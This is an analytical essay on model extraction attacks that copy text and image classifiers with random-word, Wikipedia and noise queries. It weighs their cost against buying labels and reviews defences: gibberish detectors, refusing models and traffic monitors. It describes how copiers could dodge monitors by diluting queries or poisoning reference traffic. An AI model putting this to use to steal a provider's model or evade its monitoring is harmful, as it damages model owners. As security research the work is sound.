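n(ℓ + c) > m(q + d)

The left side is the owner's cost for n training examples, each costing ℓ to label and c to collect the text or picture. The right side is the copier's cost for m queries, each costing q for the victim's answer and d to obtain the input. The formula leaves out the costs of computing, storage and staff.

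Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of copying a classifier with the cost of labelling data, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures. At Amazon's price of 4 cents per label, labelling all of them would cost $2,400, and collecting pictures from the web is practically free. One attack with artificial images needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. (The paper says this limit assumes Google's labelling price, but its own estimate for Google is $2,000, which would lower the limit to $0.0001.) An attack with 3,000 real pictures would save money at any price below 80 cents per query.

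### Whether random words escape the argument

The 2019 sentiment attack contradicts the claim that a copier needs either task data or a huge number of queries, because random words alone brought the copy within three points of the victim at 1x. In the 2024 version of their paper, Shafran and colleagues say that a copier can't save on both data and queries if answers to out-of-distribution text reveal little about real text. Krishna's results are consistent with this conditional claim, because an unaltered BERT classifier's answers to such text reveal a lot.

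A copier also cannot buy the victim's labels for random words from a labelling service. Random words have no correct sentiment for a crowdworker to find, and the graduate students in Krishna's study usually failed to guess the victims' answers to nonsense.

However, a copier could instead spend the money on labels for real text. The inequality doesn't cover this option because it compares the attack's cost with the owner's full costs, and a copier who accepts lower accuracy needs fewer labels than the owner did. The last column of the table shows how many labels each attack's budget would buy at 4 cents each. The other figures are Krishna's accuracies and the Google prices given earlier.

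| Task and attack | Cost of queries | Accuracy | Human labels for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, WIKI, 0.1x | $1.73 | 89.6% | 43 |
| SST-2, RANDOM, 1x | $62.35 | 90.1% | 1,559 |
| MNLI, RANDOM, 1x | $387.70 | 76.3% | 9,693 |
| MNLI, WIKI, 1x | $387.70 | 77.8% | 9,693 |

For sentiment, copying looks like good value, since no one is likely to reach 89.6% accuracy by training a classifier on 43 labelled reviews. The case for random words is weaker but still reasonable. In Krishna's experiments, training on 6,735 human-labelled sentences gave 90.4% accuracy, and labelling that many would cost about $269. Fewer sentences might have worked almost as well, so the true saving could be smaller than that comparison suggests.

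For natural language inference, buying labels may be better than running the attack. BERT-large reached 81.9% with 39,270 real pairs, well above either copy. Labelling a quarter of those pairs would cost about as much as the attack and might train a model at least as good as the copies. But the copier would first need the pairs, and the cost of collecting them is hard to separate from the cost of labelling, because MNLI's writers produced each hypothesis to fit a given label.

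These sums use the labelling price that Shafran and colleagues used for pictures, and labelling text may cost more. They also assume that the victim model's owner charges what Google charged for sentiment analysis. A specialised provider could charge a hundred times more, and 1x random-word extraction would then cost $6,235 even for SST-2 and no longer make sense.

Random-word extraction also requires prior knowledge that the paper's "0%" doesn't include, since that figure counts only the victim's training data. The copier still had a pretrained BERT model and a large collection of English text, and for MNLI probably a rule for pairing sentences. These are all free, so they hardly affect the cost, but without them the copier might have needed real data or far more queries.

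Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weaker when data, such as medical data, is expensive to collect. A copier who can't get real patient notes can't buy labels for them either, so copying with nonsense queries would be most valuable for medical classifiers. But it might not work, because they depend on specialised words that a list of common Wikipedia words mostly lacks.

### Data-free copying since 2023

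The 2023 version concluded that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat of extraction. The milder 2024 abstract drops a sentence that called the usefulness of such attacks questionable, and urges researchers to redefine the copier's goal.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also repeats the 2019 result, stating that random or task-agnostic queries can be enough to copy BERT-based services. This is a fair summary for sentiment, but the copy for inference trails its victim by almost ten points, so whether the claim holds there depends on how close a copy needs to be.

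The more recent image attack by Oliynyk and colleagues also needs less data and fewer queries. Their copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained on hard labels for 45,000 pictures from a pretrained generator, reached 73.8% to 78.9% accuracy, while the victims scored 91.8% to 97.1%.

But in the same experiments, copies made with only 1,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures reached about 82% accuracy, more than those made with the 45,000 generated ones. Labeling 1,000 pictures would cost $40 at the price Shafran and colleagues used.

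Pretraining seems to explain why data-free copying of image models no longer needs millions of queries. A generator with random starting weights begins by producing pure noise, so *DiMEx* (2026) uses a pretrained diffusion model to make the queries. In Krishna's attack, the queries are close to noise, but the surrogate is pretrained.

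## Whether nonsensical queries can be told from real ones

A provider that recognised nonsensical queries could refuse them or return false answers, and the copier would learn nothing. The evidence on whether providers can recognise them seems to conflict. Keskar and colleagues found that a pretrained encoder's vectors for gibberish looked much like those for real text, and suggested that this partly explains why extraction works. Krishna and colleagues had already trained a classifier that told gibberish from real text with about 99% accuracy.

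### A histogram of distances

Keskar and colleagues took 1,000 real MNLI pairs that the victim had not trained on and 1,000 gibberish pairs, and ran them through a pretrained RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. They reduced each pair to one vector by taking the highest value in each position across its tokens' vectors. If a pair had two tokens with vectors (1, 5) and (3, 2), the result would be (3, 5).

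They then found the smallest inner-product distance from each vector to any example in the MNLI training set. The histograms of these distances overlapped for real and gibberish pairs, from which they concluded that the two are difficult to separate using embeddings alone.

That conclusion is too strong, because a distance reduces a vector to one number and discards the direction. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the training texts lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0). New real texts lie at (2, 0) and (6, 0), and gibberish at (0, 2), (4, 2) and (8, 2). Every new text is 2 away from its nearest training text, so the histograms are identical. But the second number still separates the two groups, since it is 0 for all the real texts and 2 for all the gibberish.

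A large difference in one number is even easier to miss when vectors contain more numbers. Suppose a real text's vector has 1,000 numbers, each varying independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two such vectors averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. Gibberish vectors differ only in that one number varies around 5 instead of zero. Their squared distance from real vectors averages 2,025, a shift that ordinary variation would hide. But a rule that used only the shifted number, with a cut-off at 2.5, would be right 99.4% of the time.

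Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a further problem with distances between real encoder vectors. In BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, between one and five of the numbers in each vector dominate the usual similarity measures. When they removed the three most dominant of the 768 numbers in the last layer of the smaller RoBERTa, the similarities computed from the rest explained only 30% of the variation in the original ones. The dominant numbers mostly tracked a word's position and punctuation, and affected the model's predictions much less than they affected the similarities. This might be why Keskar's histograms overlapped, although Timkey and van Schijndel compared single words and did not test gibberish.

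Other distance measures work much better on the same kind of vectors. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used a pretrained RoBERTa to detect text from outside a given dataset. They set each threshold so that 95% of the dataset's own texts passed, then counted how many outside texts passed. When the dataset was newsgroup posts, no MNLI pairs or SST-2 excerpts passed.

When the dataset was IMDB reviews, 21% of SST-2 excerpts passed a test based on the distance to nearby training texts, but only 0.4% passed one based on Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the dataset's own texts vary little, such as the second number in the two-number example. Neither test worked when Uppaal and colleagues split one news collection into two sets by topic, as at least 84% of the outside texts passed each test. They did not test random words,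 but their results show how much the overlap depends on the choice of distance.

### A classifier trained to spot nonsense

Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the victim's original training and validation examples, labelled "real", from WIKI queries, labelled "fake", instead of choosing a distance in advance. They gave the classifier the victim's last-layer vector for each query and the scores for each answer. They planned for the provider to return a random answer whenever the classifier flagged a query.

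The classifier was not trained on RANDOM queries or shuffled real text, so those columns of the table show how well it handled new kinds of nonsense. Guessing would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake queries.

| Task | Input to the classifier | WIKI | RANDOM | Shuffled real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Vector and scores | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| | Vector only | 99.2% | 99.1% | 88.9% |
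| | Scores only | 90.7% | 91.2% | 82.3% |
| SQuAD | Vector and scores | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| | Vector only | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| | Scores only | 81.5% | 84.7% | 82.0% |

The vectors carried nearly all the useful information. The results likely differ from Keskar's because a trained classifier can find the directions that matter, as the cut-off rule did in the 1,000-number example. These vectors also came from a fine-tuned model, while Keskar's came from a pretrained one, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually made text from other domains harder to detect by distance.

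The MNLI classifier may have learned to detect hypotheses that nearly copy their premises, rather than nonsense in general. In every WIKI and RANDOM pair, the hypothesis repeats the premise except for at most three words. Such overlap is rare in both real and shuffled pairs, which would explain the drop in accuracy to 87.4%. If the classifier still recognised 99.3% of the real pairs, it identified only about three quarters of the shuffled ones.

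Krishna and colleagues didn't build a classifier of this kind for sentiment, where the queries have no such pattern. In the closest test, Gupta and colleagues gave RoBERTa an extra "invalid" class and trained it on sentences they had shuffled or otherwise damaged. The model caught 96.4% of invalid SST-2 inputs and 97.1% of invalid MNLI inputs, while rejecting low-confidence inputs caught only 36% and 58%. The extra class lowered accuracy on real text by 1.3 points for SST-2 and 1.9 for MNLI. The training and test sentences were damaged in the same ways, so other kinds of damage might be harder to catch.

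Copying with WIKI queries worked on MNLI even though a classifier could pick out such queries almost every time. This rules out the strong form of Keskar's explanation, that extraction requires nonsense a model can't distinguish from real text. A weaker version may still be right, in which the nonsense must vary in the directions the victim uses for its task but can differ from real text in other directions without making the copy worse.

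### A victim that can decline to answer

A victim may also reject nonsense without a separate classifier. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT-large victim on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD in which 33.4% of the training questions are unanswerable. The victim marked 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries "unanswerable".

A copier therefore got answers to about 28 of every 1,000 RANDOM queries and about 214 of every 1,000 WIKI queries. The table gives the resulting F1 scores on real questions.

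| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| RANDOM copy | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| WIKI copy | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

The RANDOM copy was useless, scoring slightly lower overall than a program that answered "unanswerable" every time would. About half of the test questions must have been unanswerable, because the overall scores are close to the averages of the other two columns. Such a program would therefore score 100 on the unanswerable questions, zero on the rest and about 50 overall. The WIKI copy's lead over it was a little under half of the victim's.

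A copier can easily notice the "unanswerable" replies and discard most of them. Krishna and colleagues point this out but don't report trying it. To collect 87,599 real answers, as many as in the 1x attack on SQuAD 1.1, a copier would need about 409,000 WIKI queries or 3.1 million RANDOM ones. The attack would be slower and more expensive but still possible, provided that the few answered queries were as useful for training as those in the SQuAD 1.1 attack.

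### Unusual customers and copiers who adapt

Honest customers also send strange text, and Krishna and colleagues didn't want to flag valid queries just because they came from an unfamiliar domain. They therefore recommend their query-detecting classifier only for tasks where copiers can't easily collect real queries, such as inference, question answering and translation between languages with little available text. Film reviews are easy to collect, so the recommendation doesn't cover the sentiment classifier, which was the one copied most successfully with random words. The outside texts that Uppaal and colleagues detected reliably were ordinary English, so a distance test could easily flag a customer with a new use for the service.

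Even a very accurate classifier would raise many false alarms if copiers were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 queries come from a copier, and the classifier is right 99.3% of the time on both real and fake queries. It would catch 993 of the copier's queries but also flag 693 of the 99,000 real ones. About two in five flagged queries would come from honest customers, who would then receive random answers.

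The classifier was trained on only one kind of nonsense, and Krishna and colleagues expect that a copier could fool it by designing another kind. They also tested watermarking, in which the provider deliberately gives wrong answers to a few queries and later looks for those answers in a suspected copy. This can only detect theft after it has happened.

### Monitoring traffic instead of single queries

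In June 2026, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested whether a provider could detect copying from groups of 1,500 queries, called windows. The method needs no examples of attacks, only past queries from genuine customers. A public sentence encoder turns each query into a vector, and a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two windows:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

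Here x and x′ are different queries from one window, and y and y′ are different queries from the other. The function k measures similarity, from 1 for identical vectors down to almost 0 for distant ones. If both windows contain the same mix of queries, the average similarity is about the same within each window as between them, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within one window, 0.7 within the other and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

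To set the threshold, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of genuine windows and chose the value that only 5% of pairs exceeded. They compared each new window with 20 genuine ones and raised an alarm if the average was above the threshold. With a single comparison, 5.3% of genuine windows caused false alarms. Averaging 20 comparisons reduced this to 0.3%.

The detector was tested on 14 combinations of attack and normal queries. Eight used Krishna's RANDOM and WIKI queries for four tasks, and four used Wikipedia sentences chosen by MeaeQ. The other two used SQuAD questions in a fixed template and generated medical questions. The detector caught every window that contained only attack queries, 93.7% of windows when attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, and 59.0% when they made up a twentieth.

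Random words were much easier to detect than WIKI queries in heavily diluted traffic, as the table of detection rates shows. When attack queries make up 5% of a window, the window contains 75 of them.

| Task | RANDOM, 5% share | WIKI, 5% share | RANDOM, 10% share | WIKI, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.0% | 52.7% | 100% | 100% |
| MNLI | 65.3% | 11.3% | 100% | 100% |
| SQuAD | 86.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 60.7% |
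| BoolQ | 90.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 51.3% |

Even the 4% detection rates could help reveal an attack over its full length. At 75 queries per window, a 1x attack on SQuAD would take 1,168 windows. A 4% detection rate would produce about 47 alarms, while the same number of windows of genuine traffic would produce three or four at the average false-alarm rate. However, the 4% figure varied a lot between runs, and the researchers did not test counting alarms across an attack.

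In the same experiments, two detection methods disagreed much as Keskar's histogram and Krishna's classifier did. One, a rival to MMD, grouped genuine queries into clusters and scored new ones by their distances from the cluster centres. On MNLI, it flagged 7.3% of genuine windows but none of the windows made up entirely of random words. By this measure, the nonsense looked more normal than real text. MMD, using vectors from the same encoder, flagged all the random-word windows.

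Most of these tests took their normal queries from standard datasets such as SST-2, and real customers probably send a wider mix. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested a monitor on real chat traffic. The monitor detected coordinated changes in topic, not extraction itself, so a customer using ten accounts to benchmark a model looked like someone copying it.

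A patient copier could also corrupt the past traffic that the detector relies on. In the June study, when attack queries made up 1% of the supposedly genuine reference queries, the detection rate for windows with a 5% share of attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference queries, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7% of clean windows.

### Free queries and inconspicuous ones

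Random words are easy to produce but conspicuous, while text like that of real customers is harder both to get and to detect. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *MISLEADER* that most existing defences rely on the copier's queries being out of distribution. They designed a defence that doesn't, because a copier with realistic queries would get past defences that do.

Natural text can still stand out from normal traffic. At a 5% share, the June 2026 detector caught 28.0% of windows containing MeaeQ's Wikipedia sentences when the normal traffic was AG News, but 94.7% when it was SST-2, which is higher than the 88.0% for random words. MeaeQ had selected sentences close to one description of a film review, and such a narrow selection may shift a window's average more than scattered nonsense does. Wikipedia sentences blend in better with news because they resemble it.

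The researchers tried two ways of choosing normal-looking queries with MeaeQ on SST-2. Both lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% with one and 78% with the other, but the detector still caught every window at a share of 10% or more.

Dilution leaves the training queries unchanged, so it shouldn't harm the copy. It costs nothing if the provider's windows combine many customers, but if the provider monitors each account separately, the copier has to supply the normal traffic. A copier would need about 1.28 million realistic cover queries to keep the 67,349 queries of a 1x attack on SST-2 at 5% of the account's traffic. At the Google prices given earlier, sending everything in one month would raise the total cost from $62 to about $1,170. A copier with that many realistic review sentences would have no reason to use random words.

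## Why unnatural queries failed in earlier experiments

Researchers had tried to learn from artificial queries long before BERT. In the best-known attempt, in 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum set out to train a neural network to read handwritten digits. Their program built new images and asked people which digit each one showed. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical image was a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7". People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed.

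*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) calls the "very disappointing" result one of the main reasons why algorithms that construct their own queries have been little used in practice. Other researchers chose queries from real data. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) proposed drawing real unlabelled inputs and asking only about those whose class was still uncertain. The attacks that picked useful sentences from Wikipedia take the same approach. Settles warned in a 2009 survey of active learning that artificial queries for language tasks might "amount to gibberish", but ten years later researchers used gibberish queries to copy a sentiment classifier.

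### Why the algorithm needed points near a boundary

Baum's algorithm builds a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit splits the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, like a line across a sheet of paper. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explain how to find one of these boundaries:

1. The program takes two real examples with different labels, such as a 5 and a 7. At least one boundary must cross the straight line between them.
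2. It asks for the label of the midpoint. If the answer is "5", a boundary must lie between the midpoint and the 7. If the answer is "7", one must lie in the other half.
3. It keeps halving the remaining stretch until it has located a point on the boundary precisely enough.
4. It finds n − 1 more points on the same boundary, where n is the number of inputs, and solves n equations for the unit's n weights.

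Freund, Seung and colleagues show in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that, for a single threshold on a line, each well-placed query halves the error, while m random examples reduce it only in proportion to 1/m. Ten answers to such queries therefore locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original distance.

The midpoint between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7 is both digits superimposed at half strength. Each further query moves closer to the boundary between the two labels, so the queries that help the algorithm most are the hardest for a person to answer. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists have found people to be inconsistent about the exact boundaries of concepts.

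The search also can't recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the boundary lies 60% of the way from the 5 to the 7, and someone calls the midpoint a "7". The program then searches between the 5 and the midpoint, where there is no boundary. Even if every later answer is right, it will settle on the 50% point. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size in later experiments, n is 784. At ten answers per point, a single hidden unit would need 7,840 answers. There are as many unknowns as equations, so no extra equations are available to average out the mistakes.

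The method worked well when a program supplied the labels. Baum and Lang used it to reproduce randomly generated networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, and reached about 98% accuracy or better in each of five trials. On two smaller networks, it reached 99% in an hour and a half, while 150 hours of ordinary training had fitted only 90% of the training data. This suggests that human answers caused the trouble with digits, although the task was also different, since real digits don't come from a small network with flat boundaries.

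Later accounts differ on what the troublesome images looked like. Angluin and colleagues describe them as ambiguous mixtures of two digits, while Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, write that they often had no structure and looked meaningless. Meaningless images may not resemble real digits at all, even if ambiguous ones do. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) offers a possible explanation for the meaningless images: real data may occupy only a thin region of all possible inputs, and points outside it may make no sense to a person. Random words are more like these images than like a blend of two real reviews.

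### Noise queries to simple models and a digit network

A copier gets labels from a model, so it doesn't matter if the queries would confuse a person. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports near-perfect copies of simple models, using queries that Krishna and colleagues describe as random noise. Most of these models worked on tables of numbers and categories, such as census records. The simplest was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its probabilities give the same kind of linear equations as a classifier's final layer. Copying such a model exactly took an average of 41 queries.

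Copying networks with one hidden layer took more queries. One such network, which predicted race from census data, had 2,225 unknown weights. A copy made with 1,112 queries matched its predictions on 98.2% of real test records and 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, moved on to image classifiers with two convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, and two ordinary layers. They assumed the copier knew this design and received soft labels. The copier sent 600,000 images of random black and white pixels. The chance that a pixel was "on" ranged from 1% in the first tenth of the images to 91% in the last. The copy had no pretraining.

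The last column of the table shows how many of the 600,000 images the victim put in its rarest class. An even split would put 60,000 in each of the ten classes.

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy recovered | Images in rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 97% | 198 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 84% | 272 |
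| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.2% | 75.3% | 79% | 12 |
| notMNIST (letters A to J) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 1% | 3,950 |

The large query budget helped make up for answers that were spread very unevenly across classes. The classifier labelled only 12 noise images as sneakers, so a copier with 60,000 queries could have expected about one. Roberts and colleagues also gave rare classes more weight in training, but the clothing copy still labelled most shoes as sandals.

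Uneven answers can't explain the failure on notMNIST. That victim model spread its answers more evenly across classes than the other three did, yet the copy labeled the vast majority of real images as the same letter. A copier can have thousands of examples of every class and still learn nothing that applies to real inputs.

The kind of noise mattered a great deal. In a smaller test on MNIST, with 60,000 images and less training, the copies scored as follows.

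| How the researchers drew the pixels | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independently, any shade from 0 to 1 with equal chance | 11.7% |
| Independently, from a normal distribution | 68.8% |
| Independently, from a Gumbel distribution | 70.0% |
| Independently, black or white with equal chance | 76.6% |
| From an Ising model, where each pixel depends on its neighbours | 98.0% |

The Ising images depict nothing, but the copy trained on them came within about a point of the victim's 99.0% accuracy. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which real images also have. That correlation can't explain why noise in which every shade is equally likely did so much worse than the other three kinds of independent noise. Its pixel values vary least, so the victim's answers may have varied too little to be useful.

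### One class takes over

Noise worked less well on deeper networks. Krishna and colleagues cite two 2019 papers, by Micaelli and Storkey and by Pal and colleagues, in which classifiers tended to assign noise mostly to a single class. Random pixels also worked badly in later image experiments by Shafran and colleagues.

Model depth can't be the whole reason. BERT-large has 24 layers, yet it was copied using random words. Pal's text classifiers were small convolutional networks, but noise queries still produced poor copies of most of them.

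The number of random parts in each query may also matter. Suppose a two-class victim adds up one contribution per word or pixel, and that random contributions favour one class on average by a tenth of their standard deviation. With n independent contributions, the total favours that class by

0.1 × √n standard deviations.

This value is 0.45 for a 20-word query, where the favoured class gets about 67% of the answers, and 2.8 for 784 pixels, where it gets 99.7%. When a query has many random parts, their individual differences average out and the slight bias decides nearly every answer.

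Real classifiers don't simply add, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A 120-word passage would give 86%, so long random passages may have contributed to the BoolQ failure. In Pal's film-review experiments, noise produced a much better copy of the classifier for short review sentences than of the one for long IMDB reviews, which also fits if the noise texts were about as long as the real ones. But noise also failed on QC, whose questions are short, so length is at most part of the explanation.

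### Five differences between the experiments

The table compares four of these cases. The last column is the 1x RANDOM attack on SST-2.

| | Digits labelled by people | Small networks on tables | MNIST digit network | BERT sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels | People | The victim | The victim | The victim |
| Where queries fall | Close to a boundary, by design | Not aimed at a boundary | Not aimed at a boundary | Not aimed at a boundary |
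| Meaningful units | No, blended pixels | Partly, since each column has a meaning | No, independent pixels | Yes, common words |
| Pretrained learner | No | No | No | Yes |
| Queries | As many as people will label | 5,410 on average | 600,000 | 67,349 |
| Result | Failed | Over 99.9% agreement | 95.9% accuracy (victim 99.0%) | 90.1% accuracy (victim 93.1%) |

No two columns differ in only one respect, so the table can't show which difference decided the results. Some of the differences also depend on each other. For example, at the prices given earlier, human labels for 67,349 queries would cost more than 40 times as much as the model's answers, and a copier who can afford that many answers doesn't need to place each query close to a boundary.

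Constructing queries near the decision boundary is also harder with text, because there is no word halfway between "dull" and "charming". Krishna and colleagues tried to do this with HotFlip, a method that alters a text in small steps to change a classifier's answer, and had "limited success". Choosing from real sentences avoids this problem. In the small-budget experiments, copies trained on the sentences where the surrogate's confidence was lowest were better than copies trained on random ones.

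Pretraining isn't always necessary, since the copy of the digit classifier started from random weights. But that copy had the same design as its victim, and its task was easy. On SQuAD, the small network without pretraining learned much less from nonsensical queries than BERT did.

### Whether random words refute the earlier finding

The random-word results show that artificial queries can train a useful classifier. The digit network had already shown this, as had Baum and Lang's own tests with a program as the labeller.

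These results don't refute Lang and Baum's observation that people couldn't label the images reliably. The students who answered questions for Krishna and colleagues had the same trouble with text. All three students in a group agreed on 15 of the 20 real questions, but on only two of the 20 RANDOM questions that every victim model had answered identically.

A copier who paid students to answer random questions would therefore have had the same problem as Lang and Baum, but the text attack succeeded by sending the questions to a model instead.

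### Whether a consistent labeller is enough

Lang and Baum wanted the true digit for each image, but a blur doesn't show any digit. Copying a text classifier avoids this problem because the aim is to reproduce the classifier, so its answer is correct by definition. A deployed classifier also normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same text, however strange the text is.

Even before BERT, Settles suggested that artificial queries could suit tasks where the labels don't come from people. His example is a robot that designed and ran experiments on yeast, with the label depending on whether the yeast grew. This approach cost a third as much in materials as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as running random experiments.

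But consistent answers are not enough for copying to succeed. The notMNIST classifier was as consistent as the MNIST one, and copying it failed completely. The victim queried with COVID-19 vocabulary also had fixed weights, so its answers were consistent too. The MNLI experiments give the most direct evidence. The same victim labelled random letters and random words with equal consistency, but the words produced much better copies.

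Freund and colleagues show with a simple game how perfect answers can fail to help. A learner has to find two hidden thresholds, each between 0 and 1. Every test question names one of the thresholds and a number, and asks whether the number is above or below it. The learner guesses each threshold at random from the values still possible. If L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two remaining ranges, the error rate is

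(L₁ + L₂) / 6

At the start both ranges have length 1, and the error rate is one third. If the learner uses every query to halve the first range, each answer gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Yet the error rate never falls below one sixth, because L₂ is still 1. The labels are all correct, but the queries cover only half of what the test covers. Queries made of medical words may have failed on MNLI in a similar way.

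The closest analogue of Lang and Baum's unsure people is a group of separately trained victims. These victims often gave different answers to the same RANDOM questions. A copier who queries only one victim never sees this disagreement, but many of the labels are still partly accidental.

The surrogate could probably average out such accidents over tens of thousands of answers, but Baum's algorithm relied on individual answers being right. Lang and Baum's experiment may therefore have failed partly because the labels were unreliable and the algorithm couldn't average them.

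Angluin and colleagues responded to that failure by studying labellers who may say "I don't know". In one version of their model, the finished classifier can give those inputs any label, since nobody could say what the right answer was. Similarly, a surrogate can disagree with its victim on nonsense and still do well on real text. But copying depends on the victim answering nonsensical queries, and the RANDOM attack failed against the SQuAD victim that could return "unanswerable".

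### Whether random words are close to real text

Awasthi and colleagues proposed using only artificial queries that differ slightly from real examples, measuring the difference by the number of positions changed. They give the example of a program learning to diagnose patients. A doctor may be able to make sense of a real patient's record with a few altered entries, but a record invented from scratch may look like gibberish.

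If distance is the number of positions where two texts have different words, a query of random words is about as far from a film review as a text can be. Each word has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the word at the same position in a given review, so a 20-word query will usually differ from the review at every position. Trained detectors can also separate nonsense from real text very accurately.

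Random words can therefore resemble real text only in the features that the classifier uses for its task. For sentiment, these features are largely individual words, which random-word queries share with real reviews and random letters mostly don't. The Ising images may work for a similar reason. Digit networks rely on local patterns of neighbouring pixels, and Ising noise contains more realistic patterns than noise with independent pixels does. The best setting for notMNIST linked neighbouring pixels more strongly than the best setting for the other three datasets, which suggests that useful noise has to suit the data.

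This explanation accounts for more of the results than consistent labelling does, because it covers differences between queries sent to the same victim. But it would be circular if "close" just meant "useful for copying", so closeness must be measured independently of how good the copy turns out to be.

Agreement between separately trained victims could show how near a query is to the original data, and Krishna and colleagues suggest studying it for this purpose. On SQuAD, agreement was highest for real questions, lower for WIKI and lowest for RANDOM, the same order as the accuracy of the resulting models. By this measure, RANDOM questions are far from real ones, but not so far that the victims' answers have nothing in common. Measuring agreement on the COVID-19 vocabulary would test whether distance explains why that attack failed. If several MNLI victims agreed on those queries as often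 as on ordinary random words, while using all three classes, distance would not be the explanation.

Another experiment could separate the labeller's effect from that of the queries by having people label 6,735 RANDOM sentiment queries as positive or negative and training a BERT surrogate on their labels. A BERT surrogate trained on the victim's soft labels for the same number of queries reached 75.9% accuracy. If human labels gave similar accuracy, the position of Lang and Baum's queries, or their algorithm's intolerance of errors, would seem to explain their failure better than the use of human labellers. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that artificial queries of this kind need a model to label them.
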